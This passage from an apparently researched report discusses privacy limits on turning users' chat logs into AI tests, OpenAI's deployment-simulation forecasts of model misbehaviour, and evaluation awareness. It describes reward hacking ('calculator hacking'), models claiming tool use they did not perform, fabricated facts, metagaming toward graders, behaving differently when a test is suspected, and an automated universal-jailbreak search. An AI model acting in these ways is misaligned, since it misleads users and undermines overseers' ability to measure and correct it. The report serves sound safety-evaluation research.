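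| OpenAI's replay study | Setting that allows model improvement | Account links and identifying details | Rates and comparisons | OpenAI |
| K-Bench | Terms of service, no individual notice | Nothing from the content | Results and rubric | K-Dense |
| RealClawBench | Employer's advance authorisation | Private details and unsafe tasks | Rewritten tasks, files and verifiers | Anyone |

A project can expose users' requests without publishing them. K-Dense published none of its users' requests but sent them unredacted to other companies, while RealClawBench published every task after careful cleaning.

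### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches made by some 650,000 people over three months. It had replaced each username with a number. Within days, two *New York Times* reporters traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people who shared her surname. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but others had already copied it.

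A person's searches can identify them in combination even when no single search does. If one American in 2,500 has a particular surname, a town of 11,000 people has only about four residents with that name, and another detail, such as a rough age, may leave one person. De-identification software can miss such combinations because it usually looks for details that identify someone directly, such as a full name or phone number.

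WildChat's hashed IP addresses create a similar risk, because the same address always produces the same hash. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the hashes and browser details to link one user's conversations. They also say that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual. That seems too confident after the AOL case, where linked searches made identification possible.

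*The Garden of Forking Prompts* linked WildChat conversations that seemed to come from one person using several IP addresses, but did not try to identify anyone. Linking by address is imprecise because many people can share a network. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped 3,099 hashed addresses that looked shared or had unusually heavy use, which together accounted for 677,000 conversations. Writing style could also link conversations. *PromptPrint* (2026) studies whether people can be identified by how they write prompts, using 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users.

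*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) measured how much personal information was left in WildChat after the cleaning. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per hashed address, and used a commercial detector to find names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. GPT-4 then labelled the task in each conversation and any sensitive topics, such as health, sex, or a job or visa application. The researchers checked 20 conversations per label by hand and dropped labels that were right less than 70% of the time. Average accuracy was 89% for tasks and 87% for the topics they kept.

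The detector found personal information in over 70% of the queries. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic that such detectors aren't designed to detect. Personal information appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, probably because people paste in whole letters and files.

The 70% figure overstates the danger. It includes names of organisations and fictional characters, and the detector sometimes mistook code for web addresses. But detectors also miss things that people would want to keep private. When one user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, the detector flagged nothing. Most of the strings it labelled as bank account numbers were access keys for online services. It correctly labelled one string as a passport number.

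Removing more text would protect users better but could ruin the test. A request to translate a birth certificate has little left to translate once the names, dates and places are removed. Human reviewers can replace such details sensibly, as they did for RealClawBench, but only on a small scale. At five minutes each, 281 tasks take about 23 hours to review, while a million conversations would take more than 40 years of full-time work.

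### How Clio studies use without releasing chats

A company can also publish patterns of use and keep the conversations private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built for this, which works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language, leaving out private information.
2. Clio converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
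3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private information.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
5. Clio arranges the remaining clusters into broader groups, which analysts can browse on a map.

Suppose a woman asks Claude about research on her tumour and gives her age and the name of her hospital. An analyst might see only the size and a short summary of a cluster of conversations about explaining cancer research.

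When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also audited 5,000 real Claude conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. But 5,000 conversations produce far fewer than 5,000 clusters, so the audit could easily have missed a rare leak.

Clio's safeguards do not amount to a mathematical guarantee. The best-known such guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. If D and D′ are two collections of chats that differ only in one person's data, a system M satisfies it when, for every possible output o,

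P(M(D) = o) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = o)

A small ε means strong protection. With ε = 0.1, adding one person's chats can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. Tamkin and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee is hard to apply to detailed text summaries, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards and test the result. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from synthetic medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and they argue in *CLIOPATRA* that such safeguards are not enough.

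The formula also helps explain why this approach can't supply test items taken directly from logs. If only one person ever typed a request, a system could copy it word for word only when that person's chat was in the data. Without the chat, the probability of that output would be zero, so no value of ε would satisfy the condition. A safe summary has to obscure the wording, files and earlier messages that make a real request useful as a test.

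Aggregate analysis can still improve a test by supplying each category's share of use, p(c) in the usage-weighted score, while people write new tasks for each category. Anthropic staff quoted by Willison said they used Clio's topics in a similar way to make Claude refuse less often. They hired people to write new data on those topics and generated more with models, without using the actual conversations. According to hugobowne's *Clio*, a digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Clio's clusters also guided the writing of 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of that model's preferences. But a new task can match a topic without matching how people ask about it, as the comparison of terse coding requests with detailed benchmark descriptions showed.

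In spring 2026 Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each institution received results from about 250,000 conversations without reading anyone's chats, and Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it.

### Legal limits in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including when a foreign company offers them a service in the EU. The law exempts anonymous data, but replacing a name with a code does not always make data anonymous, because someone may still reasonably be able to link the data back to a person.

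A company first needs a legal basis for using the data. One basis is consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given, and the user must be able to withdraw it. WildChat's separate question about publication comes much closer to this standard than a clause in general terms of service. Consent from employees is doubtful because European regulators question whether workers can freely refuse their employer. Another basis is legitimate interests, which requires the company to show that it needs the data for a legitimate aim and that this aim outweighs the person's interests. A test like K-Bench would probably have to rely on legitimate interests for any European users.

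The law also bars a company from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. If someone gives a chatbot a cover letter to shorten, it isn't obvious that using the letter to test another model is compatible with that purpose. The answer depends on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. The law allows more reuse for scientific research, provided that the researchers protect people's data properly.

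Data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions gets stronger protection, and a company generally can't use it without a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many conversations containing such data in WildChat. A company can't reliably exclude these conversations from its own logs without first scanning everyone's chats.

Even if every user consented, the logs would still include people who hadn't, because users write about others. One WildChat user asked whether it was wrong to stop texting a girlfriend after she posted a video with another boy. The girlfriend had no say in whether that question was shared. The GDPR generally requires organisations to inform people when they obtain personal data about them from someone else. It makes exceptions when informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it often would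 with a million chats.

Withdrawing consent also does little after the data is published. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that lets people donate chats and keep individual ones private. Users can have their data removed later, but the terms state that someone has probably already saved an old copy. In 2006, AOL took down search logs it had released, but copies were already circulating.

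### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

Courts can also order a company to hand over logs for a purpose that users never agreed to. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other newspapers joined the case. They wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026).

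OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample, partly because of users' privacy. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to provide all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The magistrate judge considered that removing those details, together with a court order restricting who could see the logs, sufficiently protected users' privacy.

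OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, but the court reportedly called it unusable because so much was redacted. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also say OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use. As of November 2, 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling that can decide claims without a trial, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

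The case is about copyright, but it matters to anyone who stores logs for testing. A court could demand the logs even if the company has promised to use them only for evaluation. The company can reduce that risk by deleting logs it no longer needs for testing, unless a court has ordered it to keep them.

### Whether users' messages should become tests

Many users would probably be surprised to learn that one of their private messages had become a test question. According to research cited by Mireshghallah and colleagues, people can reveal as much about themselves to a chatbot as to another person, probably because it seems anonymous and doesn't judge them. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private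 Chats*.

However, a company that never examines real use can test only for problems it has already thought of. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce spam, a pattern visible only across many conversations. Anthropic also used Clio to find where its safety filters were blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones, and fixing both kinds of mistake benefits users.

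*The Garden of Forking Prompts* points out that without public collections of logs, only companies would know how people use chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) justifies studying WildChat partly by the public's need to understand this use and partly by users' explicit consent.

How far these benefits justify using someone's messages depends largely on who sees them and whether a less intrusive method would work. OpenAI's replay study is easier to defend than K-Bench. Its conversations came from users who had left the model-improvement setting on, software removed identifying details, and the purpose was to catch harmful behaviour before release. K-Dense sent unredacted files to other companies to compare the quality of their models. It had selected only 200 sessions, so it could have asked the users for permission.

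If K-Dense had asked for consent and 30% had agreed, however, it would have had only 60 sessions. The people who agreed might also have had less sensitive or less valuable work than those who refused.

### How consent changes who is in the sample

Permission rules keep some usage out of the logs that researchers can study. OpenAI's replay study excluded temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that used the models through the API, and users who had opted out of model improvement. It also excluded conversations with attachments, though for technical reasons. Clio's published results and the 2026 pilot left out business customers too. These exclusions follow what customers agreed to, but they also remove much of the work that companies pay for.

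The effect on a safety estimate can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 answers in the traffic a company may study, and in 30 of every 100,000 in the rest. If the rest makes up 40% of all traffic, the true rate is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 per 100,000

The company would see a rate of only 10. Checking the estimate after release wouldn't reveal the mistake if the check used the same exclusions, because both would miss the customers with the most problems. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their measured rates best represent the filtered traffic.

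Voluntary sharing can make sensitive subjects either less or more common in a sample. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, raise the possibility that people who share their chats avoid such subjects. In WildChat, however, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6% of user messages as toxic, compared with 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the option to chat anonymously, without registering, attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that free access may have drawn people with less money or from countries where ChatGPT is banned.

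Letting people choose which chats to share creates another bias. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared WildChat with ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, and found much higher proportions of explanations, factual questions and code in ShareGPT. Story writing was at first the most common task in WildChat because a few heavy users wrote so many stories. It was no longer the most common once the researchers limited the sample to one conversation per IP address.

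Relying on employees avoids some of these problems, since a company can include everyone who uses its internal agent. But employees who know their employer keeps the logs may not ask about their health or a dispute with their manager. RealClawBench can therefore be a good test for that organisation but provide little evidence of how an agent would treat a customer with a private problem.

Cleaning logs to protect privacy adds its own bias. A request to translate a medical letter is more likely to contain identifying details than a question about grammar, so builders are more likely to remove it if they drop every conversation that contains such details. Masking the details keeps the letter in the sample but may make it easier or harder to translate.

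Companies could reduce these gaps without collecting more private text. A business customer could run the new model and the grader on its own logs, then report only the number of failures and the number of conversations checked. The developer would learn whether its consumer traffic gives a misleadingly low failure rate, and the customer's messages would never leave its systems. This would work only if the customer could run the model privately, which developers may be reluctant to allow before release.

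## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying conversations

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a model does its work. Before a release, a developer also needs to know how often the model will do something harmful or dishonest. OpenAI estimates this with deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model answers messages from stored conversations with an older model. Graders count the answers with each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI can repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

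Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases and published the results in June 2026. Their work builds on a December 2025 blog post by three of the researchers, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, and uses slightly refined versions of its misalignment categories. When the rate of misbehaviour changed a lot, the replays were good at predicting whether it would rise or fall, but their forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

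### From a stored conversation to a forecast

The method works as follows:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and remove the rest.
2. The new model answers that message in software meant to match the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
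4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of categories and fix a grader for each one. The grader is a model judge with a set prompt.
5. The graders label the new answers. The share they mark in each category, the misbehaviour rate, is the forecast.
6. After the release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real answers.

Suppose a user discussing a visa application with GPT-5.2 asks it to check whether the fee has gone up. The prefix ends with that question. GPT-5.4 writes its own reply, and a grader reads the reply and GPT-5.4's reasoning to see whether the model claims to have looked up the fee when it didn't. If the grader finds this fault in 200 of 100,000 replies, the forecast rate is 200 per 100,000.

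The replay covers only one answer, so it can't show how the user would respond or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Using the same grader before and after the release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools in both samples, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

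### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The study left out OpenAI employees and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as the business customers, temporary chats and attachments mentioned earlier.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as fabricating facts or claiming to work in the background. GPT-5.4's measured rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 answers for reasoning that contains a statement that the model is being evaluated to 322 for fabricated facts.

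The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor. The other uses scores on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports these scores in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. To convert the scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. Scores are available for only nine categories, all of them harmful content.

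### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. They focused on cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 13 such cases over three model changes in the nine categories with Challenging Prompts scores. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

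Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and didn't predict a direction of change. Counting these ties as misses is reasonable, because a test that no model fails can't be used to predict a change. But in the ten cases where both methods made a prediction, simulation was right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven, and both of simulation's extra successes were about help with violent crime. Simulation's advantage in this sample therefore rests on few cases.

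Simulation's one miss was significant. Both methods predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

Replays should do better at this because a random sample of conversations includes prompts that the old model handled well but a new one may fail on. Prompts chosen because the old model failed on them test only whether the developer has fixed those failures.

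### How common misbehaviour would be

Williams and colleagues measure the error in a forecast rate as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. For comparison, if the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

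GPT-5.2's rates would have predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as this method did, though The Decoder called it "a prediction method that held up". Based on the paper's table, the correlation between the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts and the actual rates is about 0.88, and the median error is about 1.5. If GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecasts instead, the correlation is 0.87 and the median error is again about 1.5. Both correlations are high largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, and those differences persist from one model to the next.

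These are some of the best and worst GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

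The main statistical test used a different score, which is lower when a forecast makes the observed count more likely. For k bad answers out of N and a forecast rate p, the score is

−[k log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)] / N

Simulation beat the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, so it provided no evidence that simulation was better.

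Three categories largely decided this result because the score gives more weight to common misbehaviour. Simulation did much better than the old rates on lying about tools, but its worse performance on fabricated facts cancelled that gain, and it also did worse on calculator hacking. The two methods were almost tied over the other 17 categories. A test dominated by so few categories can easily miss a modest advantage, so replays may still be useful. But OpenAI already has the old rates before it runs a simulation, and it has not yet shown that simulation gives better estimates overall.

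Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Selecting the categories with large changes afterwards also puts the old rates at a disadvantage, because they are by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11.

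A developer deciding whether to release a model has to start from the forecasts. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of these predicted the direction of change correctly. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, implied a fall when the rate rose. Comparing two simulations instead reduces this problem for harassment, because it implied almost no change rather than a fall.

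### When OpenAI fixed its forecasts

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded them and the planned tests in advance. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they first looked at the outcomes.

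The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the April forecasts, but these forecasts also came too late to inform the release decision. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors that had favoured simulation. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000. Correcting these errors changed the results again:

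| Stage | Simulation against old rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the final advantage over Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, even though p is below the usual 0.05 threshold, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

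Challenging Prompts is also a fairly weak baseline for this purpose. GPT-5.4 failed on none of its prompts about non-violent crime, and the fitted line predicted a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. Like WildBench and Arena-Hard, it consists of deliberately difficult prompts, which are a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user who asked for a current exchange rate, for example, might wrongly believe the model had looked it up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns rewards in training without doing what its developers intended.

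This was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit would have found it in replayed conversations before GPT-5.1's release. Replays can therefore reveal a failure that nobody had written a test for. But the evidence comes from one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit when they already knew about it.

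For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 per 100,000 answers. In a sample of 700,000 answers, a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. An audit of real conversations after the release found nothing new. The calculation assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least ten times, which one past success can't establish.

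Finding calculator hacking was easier than forecasting its rate. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected a large drop, when the rate actually more than tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations after the release. Let A be its rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, B its rate on its own prefixes, and R its actual rate. Then

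A / R = (B / R) × (A / B)

The first factor, B / R, measures the effect of the replay software, because B and R use the same model and the same source of conversations. The second, A / B, measures the effect of using old conversations.

The two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast can look accurate even when the simulation is poor. For example, if the actual rate is 20 per 100,000, the replay on GPT-5.4's own prefixes might give 10 and the replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes might give 15. In that case the software has halved the rate and the old conversations have raised it by half, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

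For GPT-5.4, the replay software caused the largest errors. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the software must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a file may no longer return what it did in the original conversation.

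This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the study covers only successive GPT-5 models, which people probably used in similar ways. A product with a major new ability could attract very different requests, which could make the error from using old conversations much larger.

Rates also vary while the same model is in use, and in the typical category they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the model's hidden instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get a wide range of conversations, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

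When Williams and colleagues summarised their work on a forum, a reader asked which replayed situations make a model suspect a test, and whether those are the ones that matter most for safety. In reply, someone pointed to tool errors and other unexpected events. The overall share of replays in which a model suspects a test doesn't show whether its suspicion is concentrated in the situations that matter most for safety.

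### Failures too rare to sample

Like rare requests, rare failures are easy for a random sample to miss. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n replays include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have a 9.5% chance of showing it at least once. A 95% chance would take about 30 million replays. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

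One case is also not enough to estimate a rate. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million replays would contain about five cases, giving a standard error of about 45%. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 100 cases, or 20 million replays.

Graders' mistakes set another limit. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000. In a million replays, it would raise about ten false alarms, while a failure with a true rate of one in 10 million would appear 0.1 times on average. With more replays, there would still be about 100 false alarms for each real failure. Someone would have to check the flagged answers by hand or with a better grader.

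### Sampling where failures are likely

Stratified sampling could find more rare failures with the same number of replays. The researchers would divide conversations into groups and replay more from the groups that seem risky. They would then weight each group's misbehaviour rate by its real share of traffic, as the usage-weighted score does with success rates.

Suppose a type of failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in the 1% that mention weapons. The failure rate within that group is then one in 100,000, so a million replays from the group would contain about ten failures, compared with 0.1 in a million random replays. Multiplying the group's measured rate by 0.01 would give the overall rate.

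The developer would need about 100 million stored conversations to find a million that mention weapons, but sorting old messages probably takes much less compute than replaying them all. Knowing which conversations to look for is harder. If some failures occur in conversations that seem harmless, the developer still has to sample those, and the estimate for them will be as uncertain as before. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes a related tool, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose useful data for safety evaluation.

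A developer could also estimate rare harm with constructed tests, by counting the dangerous requests in its logs, writing many similar ones, and measuring how often the new model gives harmful help. If one conversation in a million contains such a request and the model fails on 10% of the constructed ones, the expected rate of harmful help is one in 10 million conversations. This requires far fewer replays, but it works only if the model responds to constructed requests as it does to real ones. That is uncertain, since Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

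### New abilities and new attacks

Old logs contain few requests for abilities that no released model has had. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that more replays or better sampling would not be enough to find the failures that such abilities bring.

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with a model designed for long-running work. After incidents during internal use, it paused that use and rebuilt its safeguards. It had learned to check where a whole sequence of actions was heading as well as whether each action was allowed, and replaying one answer may not reveal that direction. OpenAI then wrote adversarial tests based on the failures, which let it check its fixes before exposing more people to the model. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use.

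Attackers also look for weaknesses that are new to a model and so can't appear in old logs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips. A jailbreak that no user has tried yet could do serious harm once it spreads, so its frequency of zero in last month's conversations would be a poor guide to the risk.

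### Auditing live traffic for unknown failures

Some failures become obvious only from what the user writes next, which a replay doesn't include. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches real conversations for such failures. Model judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something that could explain it. Models then group the problems by theme.

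One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program, to delete selected data, but it was unclear whether they meant certain cells or whole rows. Without asking which, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows and made no backup. The user reported that all their data had gone. A judge that saw only the request and the code might not have noticed anything wrong.

Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful but weak clue. For example, if mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, searching only the conversations where mood worsened would cover about 18% of all violations.

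The method is especially likely to miss harm that users enjoy or don't notice, such as flattery or a confident wrong answer that they believe. It can also find harm by luck. In one conversation, ChatGPT helped to write increasingly desperate messages asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search flagged the conversation because it attributed the distress in those messages to the user.

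More capable models make better judges. Sheahan built a test from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, in which problems were more common than in normal use. GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older o3 model at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also the closest to those of human experts. However, GPT-5 wrote some of the answers in the test, and it could miss some of its own failures if it favours its own output, as other model judges have been found to do.

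A live audit finds failures only after users have experienced them, but those failures can then become categories for the next simulation. One problem in Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT promising to do work in the background when it couldn't, is also one of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues forecast.

### Later forecasts and outside checks

The GPT-5.6 system card, from July 2026, includes forecasts for Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both Sol and GPT-5.5 and found two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed mental health responses fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

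These two changes are somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. If nothing had changed, chance could produce about one false alarm for every ten categories tested.

OpenAI also checked the replay software by comparing GPT-5.5's replayed answers with its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and most differences were consistent with noise. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's behaviour in most categories, but it doesn't test how well OpenAI can forecast a new model's behaviour.

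There was no such test for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had published forecasts for that model, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. It plans to prioritise these comparisons in future system cards. If OpenAI ran the old measurement procedure alongside the new one for one release, it could improve the method and still check its forecasts.

By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside monitoring during training and internal use. Outsiders can't check the simulation's forecasts against the private logs, but some may soon learn more about OpenAI's other alignment tests. In November, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will investigate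 how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and share their findings publicly.

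## Whether models can tell a test from real use

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would with real users. Models can often recognise a test, and researchers call this ability or tendency evaluation awareness. Some models tell the tester that they have noticed. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

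Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If a is the share it takes to be tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

(1 − a) × 1%

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of the conversations a model classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If the model recognises 99% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, the test will show a rate of 0.01% while users experience 0.95%, which is 95 times as high. Replayed conversations would give the correct rate if the model classified them as tests exactly as often as it does real ones.

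### Three measures of awareness

The simplest measure is detection, in which a model reads a finished transcript and says whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures whether a model can tell the two apart when asked, but the model that produced the transcript may never have considered the question.

Stated awareness is when a model writes, unprompted, that it seems to be in a test. Another model, called a monitor, reads its reasoning and looks for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", which OpenAI's o3 occasionally made.

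Metagaming is reasoning about the grader or overseer, such as which answer will earn a reward or whether hidden tests will run later. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) explain in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that a model can do this without believing it is being tested. A model that obeys a user only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even in real use. The model can also be wrong about what the grader will reward.

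Stated awareness and metagaming are both measured from what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models using a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. At each model's best layer, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but the probe could be detecting the prompts' format rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

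### From the first measurement to GPT-5.2

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first broad measurement of how well models can tell a test from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark of this ability in frontier models.

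Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2 in their work on deployment simulation. GPT-5.2 produced the answers in real ChatGPT conversations, replays of its own earlier conversations, and various constructed tests. Separate calls to GPT-5.2 did the detection.

| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
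| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
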